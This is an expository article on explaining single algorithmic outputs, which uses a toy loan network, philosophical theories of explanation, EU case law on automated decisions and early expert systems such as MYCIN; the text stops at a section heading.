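# Explaining how a single algorithmic output was produced: step-by-step accounts and what makes them good explanations

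## What is being asked when someone asks how an output was produced?

A step-by-step account of an algorithmic output describes the operations that led from one input to one result, such as from a loan application to a refusal. Computer scientists who produce such accounts, or alternatives to them, call their field explainable AI (XAI). Philosophers of science are also interested, since they have argued since at least the 1940s about what it takes to explain anything. The demand for explanations comes mostly from people outside both groups whom a model has scored or sorted, and in some cases the law supports them. But "explain this output" can mean several different things, and an explanation that answers one of them is often useless for another.

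### A trained model and one pass through it

A model in this sense is a mathematical function that takes in numbers and produces numbers. In a traditional, rule-based program, people write the rules that turn inputs into outputs. In machine learning, as Beisbart and Räz point out in *Philosophy of science at sea* (2022), the creators specify only how the algorithm learns to make predictions. In supervised learning, the dominant variety, the algorithm works through examples labelled with the correct answer and adjusts the numbers inside the function, called weights or parameters, to bring its predictions closer to the labels. To apply the trained model to a new input, the computer carries out the arithmetic once, from input to output, using the weights set during training.

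A neural network arranges this arithmetic in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its incoming numbers by weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum, z. A popular choice is max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, and a network with many of them is called deep.

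The loan network, an invented example, is small enough to work out on paper. Its inputs are an applicant's income, x1, and debt, x2, both in tens of thousands of euros. It has two hidden units and one score:

- h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)
- h2 = max(0, x2 − 1)
- s = 2·h1 − 3·h2

Unit h1 measures how far income exceeds debt, and h2 measures how far debt exceeds €10,000. The bank grants the loan if s is at least 0.

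An applicant with an income of €30,000 and a debt of €20,000 is represented as (3, 2), in units of €10,000. Then h1 = max(0, 3 − 2) = 1 and h2 = max(0, 2 − 1) = 1, so s = 2·1 − 3·1 = −1. The score is below zero, so the bank refuses the loan. Later sections use the same applicant.

The calculation just given is a trace, a complete record of the operations that turned one input into one output. It fits on two lines because the network has only nine parameters, three of them zero. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, a model for text and images that anyone can download, has 2.8 trillion parameters. A computer could record a trace for that model too, but no one could read all of it.

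### Four questions in one request

An applicant who asks the bank to explain the refusal may want to know how the score was produced, which the trace shows. In *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Mittelstadt counts "How was a specific output produced?" among the questions of interpretability, which concern the model itself. He separates these from questions about how people designed, tested and governed the system, and from the question of which records an investigator would need.

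More often, perhaps, she wants to know why she got this result and not the one she expected. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of philosophical and psychological research on explanation, reports that people nearly always ask "Why P rather than Q?" and rarely just "Why P?". P is the fact and Q is the foil, which people often leave unstated. Interviews in *Questioning the AI* (2020) support this for AI products. Users asked how the system had arrived at an answer mainly when the answer surprised them, and the available tools struggled to answer "why not" questions. One interviewee complained that LIME, a tool that lists the features that weighed most in a prediction, could report that a garment would not sell because it was boot cut, but not whether a skinny cut would have done better.

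The foil decides what counts as an answer. Miller takes three kinds of contrast from the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, and the loan network can illustrate each:

- *Why did the bank refuse the loan rather than grant it?* Because the 3 points lost for debt outweigh the 2 points gained for surplus income.
- *Why did it refuse her but accept her neighbour, who earns €40,000 and owes the same €20,000?* The neighbour scores 2·2 − 3·1 = 1, and the whole difference lies in income.
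- *Why did it refuse her this year but accept her last year, when she earned the same and owed €10,000?* Last year's score was 2·2 − 3·0 = 4, and the whole difference lies in debt.

Her own trace is the same in all three cases. Van Bouwel and Weber also believe that some questions have no foil at all, and that a good answer to these "plain fact" questions follows an uninterrupted causal chain. Most of the researchers Miller surveys disagree and think every why-question has an implicit foil. If plain-fact questions exist, a full account of the steps is the natural reply to them. Otherwise, such an account always contains more than the person asked for. Theories of explanation also differ on this point.

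Someone may also want to know how the model came to be as it is, for example why the network multiplies excess debt by 3 and not by 1. The trace can't explain this because it takes the weights as given. The answer lies in the training examples and in the choices of the people who set up the training. "Why" has two senses here, which Miller borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. It can mean "how come?", which calls for a process, or "what for?", which calls for a purpose. Planets are round because of physics, whereas ball bearings are round because someone wanted them to be. Both senses apply to a weight in a trained model, since training produced it and a designer chose what the training should aim at. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) makes finer distinctions, using four questions that the biologist Niko Tinbergen asked about animal behaviour: which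 mechanism causes it, how it develops during a life, what it is for, and how it evolved. Applied to AI, the question about evolution becomes one about the incentives that shaped today's dominant models.

Finally, the applicant may be asking whether the refusal was right, meaning either that she would have failed to repay or that the bank had good grounds for turning her down. A justification, in the usage Miller adopts, shows why a decision is good and need not describe the process that led to it. An accurate account of the process may also fail to justify the decision. The arithmetic above contains no error, but that does not establish that anyone should lend money by that formula.

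### The thing explained and the thing that explains

Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum and whatever explains it the explanans. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations of AI, uses a network's classification of one image as its standard example of an explanandum. It reserves the word "explanation" for the process that leads from explanandum to explanans, while many other writers use the word for the product. The difference matters when someone reports that an explanation is bad, because the fault may lie in the method or in one of its results.

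For the loan network, "the score of (3, 2) is −1" and "the bank refused (3, 2) but accepted (4, 2)" are two different facts to explain. The two-line trace could explain either one, and so could the sentence "you owe too much for your income", which is shorter and vaguer.

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, call an explanation local if it explains a single prediction and global if it explains the whole model. For example, the loan network approves everyone who owes €10,000 or less, even a person with no income, because h2 is then zero and nothing can push the score below zero. This global fact does not explain why the network refused (3, 2). A local explanation does not have to list every step, and Mittelstadt allows that one decisive feature value may be enough.

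Some questions that seem to be about a single output are about the world rather than the model. A doctor who asks why a scan shows a malignant tumour may want to learn about tumours. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, distinguish explaining a model from using a model to explain the world. Their example is AlphaFold2, a network that predicts the structures of proteins from their amino acid sequences. Its predictions do not supply the mechanism by which proteins fold.

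### Opacity and faithfulness

People call a model opaque, or a black box, when they can see its inputs and outputs but not why one leads to the other. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, trace the idea to Paul Humphreys, who wrote in 2004 about computer simulations with too many steps to inspect directly. They also cite a list by the sociologist Jenna Burrell, which adds secrecy by companies or states and the observer's lack of technical knowledge as sources of opacity. If a bank kept the loan network's formulas secret, publishing them would remove the opacity due to secrecy but not the opacity due to size. Beisbart and Räz stress that scientists may know every parameter of a deep network and still be unable to match the activity of its units to features they recognise in the data.

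It also matters what is opaque. Kathleen Creel, another philosopher whom Doboszewski and Elder discuss, distinguishes knowledge of the algorithm as a whole, of its realisation in code, and of a particular run on particular hardware with particular data. A question about one output is partly a question about one run. Anders Søgaard distinguishes not knowing why a network gives output y for input x from not knowing how its parameters got their values from the training data. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) uses "learning opacity" for a related gap, the lack of understanding of how the weights evolve during training. The loan network is as transparent as a model can be in Søgaard's first sense, but its definition includes no training history, so we can't tell from it how the parameters got their values.

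Because large models are hard to read directly, many XAI methods approximate their workings from the outside. The resulting explanations can differ in faithfulness, the degree to which they match what the model actually computed. Schuster and Boge warn that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter, and rankings of feature importance may reflect correlations in the data or quirks of the method. Even the loan network can be misread in this way. Someone who examined only applicants with debts of €20,000 would see the bank refuse everyone who earns less than €35,000 and accept the rest. The explanation "The network requires an income of €35,000" would fit every observed case. Yet no step in the network compares income with that figure, and an applicant who owes €10,000 gets the loan at any income.

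A complete description would solve this problem but be as hard to grasp as the model itself. Schuster and Boge, following Søgaard, treat this as a trade-off in which the best balance depends on the explanation's purpose. A researcher looking for a bug needs more faithful detail than a user deciding whether to rely on one prediction.

### Explaining is not yet understanding

A person can have a correct explanation and still not understand what it explains. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) defines an explanation as information that contributes to someone's understanding of an explanandum (the thing being explained), where that someone represents a target group and has a certain context and goal. By this definition, the trace of (3, 2) explains the refusal to a reader who can do the sums, but perhaps not to one who can't.

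On a common view, understanding gives people abilities that knowing a fact alone does not. Boge and Mosig illustrate this with scurvy. The naval surgeon James Lind showed in the eighteenth century that lemons cured the disease, and the British navy introduced a daily ration in 1797. But the remedy kept failing unpredictably for more than a century, because people boiled the juice, stored it in copper or replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes. Only the identification of vitamin C explained the failures, and it also led to a cheap synthetic cure. Knowing why lemons worked enabled people to act when lemons failed. For the loan applicant, the corresponding ability would be to work out how a smaller debt would affect her score.

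Philosophers distinguish understanding why something happened from understanding a whole subject (objectual understanding). Beisbart and Räz note that understanding why requires explanatory information, while objectual understanding may not. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) links explanations of single predictions to understanding why, and global stand-in models to objectual understanding, but finds no consensus on how understanding depends on explanation. It is better established that the feeling of having understood is a poor guide to actual understanding, because hindsight and overconfidence feed it. A user's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is good.

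### How many facts bear on one rejection?

Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, uses a hiring example to show how many kinds of facts can be relevant. Nora, a competent candidate, applies for a job at company X. A deep network predicts from her CV how well she would perform, and the company rejects her. Kasirzadeh divides the process behind this prediction into five stages and asks about each: the training data, the learning process, the algorithm's reasoning, the representation of Nora as a set of measured features, and how the result depends on those features.

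This gives six kinds of explanation, three of which concern features and cases. A correlational explanation shows which of Nora's features correlate with the prediction, and how strongly. A causal or counterfactual explanation identifies features that the result depends on. For instance, her ethnicity may have lowered her score. An example-based explanation compares her with Aron, who has a very similar CV but stayed longer in his jobs and got the post.

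The other three kinds of explanation concern the algorithm's design. Mathematical and optimality explanations cite what the algorithm optimises, such as a low probability that the new employee will quit. The recommendation might have been different if training had used a different measure of error. Representational explanations cite the choice of features. A model that takes in only age, education, gender and length of previous employment cannot take into account Nora's record of overcoming extremely difficult circumstances. Training data explanations cite the examples the algorithm learned from. It would have learned different patterns from a data set limited to applicants under 24.

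Kasirzadeh regards the six as complementary and sees no point in asking which is right, though she does not demand all of them for trivial uses such as sorting pictures of dogs by breed. The framework is useful because it shows that an output can have more than one explanation. However, it groups together facts that explain different things. The error measure and the training data were the same for Nora and Aron, so they cannot explain why he got the job and she did not. They matter when the foil is what another algorithm would have recommended for Nora. They affect her result only through the weights and the chosen features, which are where a trace begins.

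Kasirzadeh also holds that assessing an explanation involves social and ethical values. If the model used gender, "because she is female" may be true and easy to understand, but Kasirzadeh denies that it is a good explanation where law or ethics rules out using gender. One could object that the sentence might explain a terrible decision very well, and be exactly the explanation Nora would need to contest it.

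### Different explanations, different standards

Different questions should have different tests for a good answer. In *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, Yao (2021) sorts explanations by what would make them succeed. Yao uses two axes, one from the model's mechanism to its social setting and the other from the particular case to the general pattern, and names each of the four combinations. The middle column applies these categories to the loan network.

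| Type in Yao's taxonomy | Question about the loan network | Standard of success |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic (mechanism, particular) | What in the calculation led to −1? | It identifies what in the model contributed to this output |
| Expectation (mechanism, general) | What scores does the network tend to give? | Its generalisations hold across cases |
| Explication (social, particular) | Can this applicant follow the reason for her refusal? | The recipient understands |
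| Role (social, general) | Should such a network decide on loans? | The use fits what society expects of that role |

None of the four replaces another. Yao illustrates this with a wrong prescription. The person who wrote it was entitled to prescribe because she was a doctor, but to find out what went wrong, someone still has to check her judgement and her instruments. The taxonomy also separates two ways an explanation can be good. It can be true to its object, which philosophers call factivity, and it can produce understanding. Teachers start with Newtonian physics because it helps students understand, although relativity has superseded it as the truer account.

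A trace belongs in the diagnostic row, and Yao makes modest claims for that row. After a plane crash, data from the flight recorder may point investigators to an anomaly, and they then turn to the pilots, the maintenance crews and the rules of the industry. But the other rows depend on this one, since an explanation that an applicant can follow should also match the mechanism that produced her result. Yao's sorting looks too generous here, because Yao classes saliency maps and LIME as Diagnostic, and Schuster and Boge question the faithfulness of both methods. A bank that turned an unfaithful saliency map into one clear sentence could meet the standard for Explication and still tell the applicant something false about her refusal.

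## Why are explanations of single decisions demanded, and what does the law require?

A refused loan applicant might use an explanation to dispute the decision or to change her finances. The bank's engineers might use one to find a fault in the model, and citizens might use one to hold a public authority to account. Some philosophers argue from these uses that people have a right to an explanation, while others think a sufficiently accurate model needs no explaining. EU law gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but a step-by-step account of the computation would rarely meet this requirement on its own.

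### What people can do with an explanation

Someone who contests a decision may dispute its facts or its reasoning. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, argues that access to the data can settle a dispute about facts, but that nobody can rebut reasoning they don't know. Suppose the bank had recorded a debt of €20,000 for an applicant who owes only €10,000. She could correct the mistake once she saw her file. If the file is right, she might still object that the loan network counts her debt twice, once when h1 deducts it from her income and again when h2 penalises everything above €10,000, but she could not learn this from a list of the data used.

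An explanation could also help the refused applicant plan, by showing her that the network would accept her if she either paid off €2,000 or earned €5,000 more. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argued in 2022 that people have a right to explanation because they need it for informed self-advocacy. In Buijsman's summary of her view, self-advocacy includes representing one's interests, navigating a system of rules to reach one's goals, and getting mistakes and unfairness corrected afterwards.

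Buijsman also discusses philosophers who give related reasons for demanding explanations. Vaassen thinks that people need explanations to shape their lives according to their own goals. Chan holds that respecting a patient's dignity and autonomy requires doctors to be able to explain a diagnosis or recommended treatment. Lazar argues that AI systems create and intensify relations of power, which in a democracy must meet standards of legitimacy. These arguments concern people's control over what happens to them, so they would hold even if explanations never improved decisions.

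Explanations may also help developers find and fix errors. Tesla's driving software once mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, and cars slowed down on the highway. The cause is easy to guess from the moon's shape and colour, but the causes of many other errors are harder to guess. If developers knew why a model went wrong, they could perhaps fix only that fault. Buijsman admits that this may be partly wishful thinking, since developers can do little to a model except retrain it on different data.

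When governments use algorithms, the public also has an interest in explanations. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk describes "Catch and Revoke", a policy the US State Department announced in March 2025. The department used an AI tool to search foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for terrorist groups. Observers counted 1,400 revoked visas in the first month and a half. The government showed the students no evidence and did not explain what part the tool played in its decisions, so neither the students nor the public could judge whether the policy worked as announced.

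### The argument from accuracy

The opposing view is based on the harm that errors cause. If an opaque model makes fewer mistakes than an explainable one, a hospital that insists on the explainable one will miss more diseases and order more needless tests. London (2019) makes this argument and adds that doctors have often relied on treatments without knowing why they work. In response to the worry that opaque models may hide discrimination, Krishnan (2020) argues that one can detect it by comparing the outcomes of different groups, without understanding the model. Buijsman connects such arguments with John Rawls's idea of imperfect procedural justice, under which a procedure such as a criminal trial is just if it reaches the right result often enough.

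*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) develops computational reliabilism, a theory of when someone is justified in believing an algorithm's output. On this theory, a person is justified if and only if a reliable algorithm produced the output. A reliable algorithm is one that gives true outputs most of the time, where "true" means adequate for the purpose at hand. Durán rejects the view that a person is justified if someone has shown the path that led to the output and she has reasons to believe that the algorithm really took that path.

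Someone needs evidence that the algorithm is reliable, though nobody needs to see the steps that led to its output. Durán looks for this evidence in the algorithm's technical performance, the scientific practice around it, and its acceptance by a competent community. He compares it to a microscope, which biologists trust because its makers applied the laws of optics, observers know how to use it properly, and a trained community can accept or reject what those observers report.

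This means reliability requires more than a good test score. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 ID photos to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of predictive accuracy, on which 1 is perfect. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the network had not merely memorised its examples. Durán still considers it unreliable because facial traits alone don't justify believing that someone is a criminal.

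Durán uses the same case against transparency. Anyone who examined the network could find the functions that led it to label a face "criminal", he argues, but citing those functions to justify the label would be circular. This is a fair objection to treating the path as proof that the output is right, but it has less force against inspecting the path for signs that the output is wrong. The network relies only on facial measurements, and this fact about how it works is an excellent reason to distrust it. Durán grants in a footnote that defenders of explainable AI could try to link an output to expert knowledge in this way.

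### Accurate models, worse decisions

In the main reply, Buijsman accepts, for the sake of argument, that only outcomes matter. In high-stakes settings, a person usually makes the final decision and may ignore a model's good advice or follow its bad advice. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Those without help were right 55.5% of the time. Those who could revise their answers after seeing the answers of a model that was 86% accurate were right only 53.9% of the time. They kept their own answer in 72% of the cases where they disagreed with the model.

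Experts may make the opposite mistake. Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job candidates with the help of a model. Recruiters whose model was 85% accurate did worse than those whose model was 75% accurate, and spent less time on the task. In another study, 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group worked with GPT-4, an OpenAI model far weaker than today's. With its help they did 40% better at product innovation but 23% worse at a business problem for which the model lacked some of the context. Those who had taken a short training session in using GPT-4 did 29% worse on the business problem, probably because they copied more of the model's text.

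These results are good evidence that the quality of people's decisions depends on more than the accuracy of the model they use. The evidence that explanations would help is weaker. In several experiments, participants who saw which features had mattered, or which changes would have altered the output, did little or no better than others. Buijsman replies that they were also no better at predicting the model's outputs, so the explanations had probably not made them understand the model. He also has some positive evidence. In two studies, explanations designed to make the model's answers easy to check reduced blind reliance and improved performance. In a third, by Spatola, people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot. Those who saw only its answers relied on it more than those who also saw explanations, and they kept relying on it after its accuracy had dropped.

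A reliabilist can accept all this, because Durán treats the way people use and maintain an algorithm as part of what makes it reliable. One could therefore test person and model together and approve only the combinations that perform well. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system still leads to better results, its outcomes give no reason to object to it. The two philosophers also ask different questions. Durán asks when researchers may believe an output, whereas Buijsman asks when it is acceptable to use a model for decisions with serious consequences, and he does not claim that belief requires an explanation.

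However, an applicant can't tell from a model's overall success rate whether her own result is correct. If the model is right in 95 cases out of 100, she could be among the other five. For the same reason, Buijsman finds it insufficient to publish a system's goals, error rates and known biases. This would let people object to the system as a whole, but a system can be acceptable overall and still treat someone wrongly.

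Buijsman doubts that current methods can explain complex models properly, so he asks for an explanation of the decision rather than the model. He argues that institutions should avoid systems whose output largely settles the decision and leaves people only to check it. They may use an opaque model in a supporting role, provided that someone can explain the final decision without referring to the model. The weakness of this proposal is that a low score may sway a loan officer who has seen it, even if the reasons she gives never mention it. Her explanation would then be unfaithful to how the decision was made.

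### Who gains power from an explanation?

Pamuk agrees that governments owe people explanations, but thinks the usual kinds can leave citizens more dependent. She begins with counterfactual explanations, which name a change to the input that would have changed the output. An immigration service might tell an applicant that she would have received a residence permit if she'd had more money in the bank or no dependants. Software can find these changes by varying the inputs, without revealing the model's logic. People can easily understand these explanations and act on them at once, and knowing how to reverse a bad decision lets them make long-term plans.

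Pamuk objects that people must take this advice on trust, because they don't learn the reasons for the decision and so cannot judge whether the advice makes sense. Usually many different changes would have changed the decision, and whoever chooses which one to mention influences how people live. The bank could truthfully tell the loan applicant either to pay off €2,000 or to earn €5,000 more. More is at stake with child protection algorithms such as the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which estimates the risk that a child will come to harm at home. Pamuk imagines such a system telling parents that they could keep their child if they stopped drinking, had mental health treatment or moved house. Few parents would feel free to refuse, even if the advice explained little. Those who complied would also confirm the model's patterns and so make the model harder to reform.

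A government could instead publish as much as possible about the model, such as its architecture and parameters. Pamuk objects that most citizens cannot understand this material, so experts from private AI companies would become unaccountable intermediaries. She proposes "system-level justification", which means explaining to the public in plain terms how a system distributes benefits and burdens, and defending that distribution by standards that citizens have settled politically.

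Her proposal suits the question of whether a government should use a system at all. It would be less help to a student whose visa the government revoked because the tool misread one post. Her objection to counterfactuals is also weaker when people receive other information with them. A loan applicant who knows that debt counts twice can check the bank's advice and look for a cheaper way to qualify.

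### A phone contract for €10 a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), ruled on what an explanation of a single automated decision must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused to enter into or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer, referred to as CK in the judgment, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had rated her finances as insufficient.

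Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people may demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Austria's data protection authority ordered D&B to give CK this information. The company went to court, claiming that a trade secret excused it from disclosing more than it already had. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that D&B had broken the law. The company had sent CK a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which did not let her understand how the score was produced. There were also clear signs that the information was wrong, since the score CK received showed very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal rated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

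D&B disclosed nothing further, and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the decision. CK then sued in Vienna's Administrative Court, which asked an expert what the company had to reveal. The expert's list came close to a full trace: the data about CK, the mathematical formula, the value D&B had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted D&B to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check all this. In 2022 the Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

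The GDPR's rules concern decisions based solely on automated processing, but the phone operator, not D&B, had turned CK down. Before ruling on CK's case, the CJEU had to finish another that dealt with this problem, about the credit agency SCHUFA. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a guide by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that under the 2023 SCHUFA ruling, a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract.

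On 27 February 2025 the CJEU held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism behind an automated decision worked and of its result. People may contest automated decisions, and the court reasoned that they cannot do so effectively without understanding the reasons. A company must therefore describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used, even if the calculation is complex. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must also be able to understand how the company used them.

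The CJEU also held that a company does not fulfil this duty merely by handing over a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step in detail, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough. It suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of to what extent different data would have changed the result.

The court objected to step-by-step descriptions because they are long and difficult. It did not deny that the steps explain the result or forbid companies to disclose them. For the loan network, the two-line calculation with a sentence about each line might well be acceptable. The word "actually" also rules out a plausible story that doesn't match what the company did, so customers can demand an explanation that is both faithful and easy to follow. The suggestion about different data fits this less well, because "With €2,000 less debt you would have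 got the loan" is true and clear but doesn't describe a procedure.

If the Vienna court confirms that the scores contradict each other, D&B must explain the difference. The CJEU also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access to their data where this would reveal a trade secret. A company that claims such a secret must show the information to the authority or the court, which then decides how much the customer may see. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the judgment, calls this a first step because consumers still have no right to obtain such information directly. A customer like CK may therefore have to rely on the authority or court to check whether the explanation she receives is true.

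### The AI Act's right to explanation

If a bank employee considers a score along with other facts before refusing a loan, the refusal may fall outside the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions. *Article 86* of the EU's 2024 AI Act, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, offers some protection here. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk AI system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and school admissions, but not critical infrastructure, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. It requires less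 detail about the model than the CJEU does, because it covers the system's role rather than its inner logic.

It is uncertain whether anyone can use this right yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through Regulation 2026/1744. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, shows that Article 113 still sets 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and does not list Article 86 among the exceptions, so the right has formally applied since then. But the amendment postponed the main rules on high-risk systems in Annex III to 2 December 2027, including Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. A bank could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until that date, so nobody can invoke Article 86 before it.

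Article 111 strengthens the bank's argument. For high-risk systems already in use when the postponed rules take effect, the Act applies to private operators only if the system's design later changes significantly. The right to explanation therefore seems to have little practical effect before December 2027, and it may have little after that for older systems.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, but they have not changed so far. They currently ban decisions based solely on automated processing, with exceptions such as explicit consent or necessity for a contract. According to AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a critical position paper, the Commission wants to abandon this general ban. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that an early compromise text among the member states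 had dropped the proposed change to the rules' structure. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the European Parliament should settle its position in February, and that the two sides can begin negotiating only after that.

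## Is a complete record of the steps an explanation?

A computer can record every operation that led to an output. For the loan network this record has only eight steps, but for a large model it would be far too long for anyone to read. Philosophers disagree about whether such a record explains the output. Some think it does, and that length only makes the explanation harder to understand. Others object that an explanation must leave out irrelevant steps, fit many cases into one pattern, or cite genuine laws or causes. The question had already come up in the 1970s, when researchers built medical programs that could list their own steps and then found that these lists left many of the users' questions unanswered.

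### Programs that listed their own rules

Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to help doctors identify the bacteria behind an infection and choose antibiotics. Its medical knowledge consisted of hundreds of IF–THEN rules based on expert judgement. Under Rule 9, for instance, if an organism was round and a standard staining test showed it to be "gram-negative", MYCIN inferred with a certainty of 0.8 that it was *Neisseria*.

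When MYCIN asked a question during a consultation, the doctor could type WHY instead of answering. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues reproduce a session in which MYCIN asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital. When the doctor typed WHY, MYCIN displayed rule 37. Under this rule, a gram-negative, rod-shaped organism that can live with or without oxygen probably belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae if the patient did not catch it in hospital. All the conditions except the last had already been established. A second WHY brought up rule 3, which used the organism's family to work out its identity. HOW worked in the opposite direction, from a conclusion to its grounds. When the doctor asked how MYCIN had established the organism's need for oxygen, it cited rule 27, and it printed "You said so" for the result of the staining test.

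MYCIN drew these replies from a "history tree", which recorded each goal it had pursued, the questions and rules it had tried, and why any rule had failed. The replies were therefore faithful to what the program had done. But MYCIN always treated WHY as a question about which rule needed the requested information and what that rule was used to find out.

### What the rules left out

William Clancey discovered how little a record of MYCIN's steps conveyed when he tried to turn the program into a tutor for medical students. His *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, discusses a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug binds to growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN contained the rule but none of these reasons, because it could apply the rule without them.

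The order of MYCIN's questions was equally hard to explain. A doctor who considers one disease before another usually has a strategy. MYCIN tried the rules for each goal in numerical order, and they were numbered in the order people had entered them. If a student asked why the program had considered one hypothesis before another, the true answer was often that the rule for the first one had a lower number, which taught the student nothing about medicine.

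William Swartout found similar faults in the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, an MIT program that recommended doses of digitalis. This heart drug is poisonous in amounts only slightly larger than the useful dose. The program could translate the record of a run into English. For a patient with myxedema, a thyroid disorder, it printed that it had added myxedema to one list of conditions, removed it from another, set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67 and added myxedema to the reasons for reduction. In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) objects that three of these four steps are only record-keeping and more likely to confuse a doctor than to help. The printout showed the important point, that the patient would get a smaller dose, only as the number 0.67.

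The record also did not show why a smaller dose was sensible. Swartout compares such programs to someone who can bake a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. In trials described in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981), a user wanted to know why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout himself had to explain that the patient was due for surgery, which can make people more sensitive to the drug.

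His solution was XPLAIN, a system that wrote the advisory program from a store of medical facts and principles and recorded how it had done so. When a user asked why the program needed the patient's blood potassium level, XPLAIN could print the reason. Low potassium and digitalis both make a dangerous heart rhythm more likely, so the program lowers the digitalis dose if potassium is low.

One of the two complaints in these criticisms is that a trace does not justify the rules. Clancey had once regarded such justifications as objective documentation of why a rule was correct, but in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993) he called them "post-hoc design rationales", which help people see why someone wrote the rule. On this view, they explain why the program was written as it was, not how it reached one output, so a trace could explain the output without them. XPLAIN's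 remedy would not work for a trained network, because nobody chose its weights one by one for reasons a system could have recorded.

The complaint about record-keeping is a bigger problem for the view that a trace explains the output. The record-keeping steps happened, so a complete record has to include them, but they made no difference to the dose.

### The trace of a neural network

MYCIN's rules at least mentioned bacteria and hospitals, whereas a neural network's trace consists of arithmetic. For the applicant with an income of €30,000 and a debt of €20,000, or (3, 2), it contains eight operations:

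1. 3 − 2 = 1
2. max(0, 1) = 1
3. 2 − 1 = 1
4. max(0, 1) = 1
5. 2 · 1 = 2
6. 3 · 1 = 3
7. 2 − 3 = −1
8. −1 is less than 0, so the bank refuses the loan.

A large language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the model has a trillion parameters and uses each once per token, with about one multiplication and one addition per use, the trace of a single token would have roughly two trillion entries. Reading one entry per second without a break would take more than 60,000 years, and reading the trace of a 500-token answer would take over 30 million years. The real figure depends on the design. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which shortens the trace, while networks that process images apply the same weights at many places, which lengthens it.

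Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*. Functional transparency is knowledge of an algorithm, structural transparency is knowledge of how code realises it, and run transparency is knowledge of a particular run on particular hardware. The loan network's formulas provide functional transparency. Its code would also show whether the program calculates h1 before h2 or both at once.

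A trace mainly provides run transparency, which can matter even when the formulas are public. For example, an applicant who earns €25,000 and owes €16,000 has h1 = 0.9, h2 = 0.6 and s = 1.8 − 1.8 = 0 according to the formulas, so she should get the loan. But computers store most numbers in binary with limited precision, and 1.6 has no exact binary form. In the standard 64-bit format, her score comes out at about −4 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is below zero, so the computer refuses her. Someone who knew only the formulas could not explain the refusal.

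In other respects a trace reveals less than the formulas do. Both hidden units are positive for (3, 2), so every number in the list above would be the same if the network had h1 = x1 − x2 and h2 = x2 − 1, without the max function. But the two versions can give other applicants different scores. The loan network gives someone with no income and a debt of €10,000 a score of 0 and accepts them, whereas without the max function the score would be −2.

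Creel also points out that someone can have all the code and still lack functional transparency. In genetic programming, software creates new programs by recombining and mutating parts of old ones, and people often struggle to tell which algorithm the selected program uses. She does not think speed makes a process opaque, though. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to follow, but anyone can inspect it afterwards. A trace therefore solves the problem of speed, but its size is still a problem.

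### Four theories on which the steps explain

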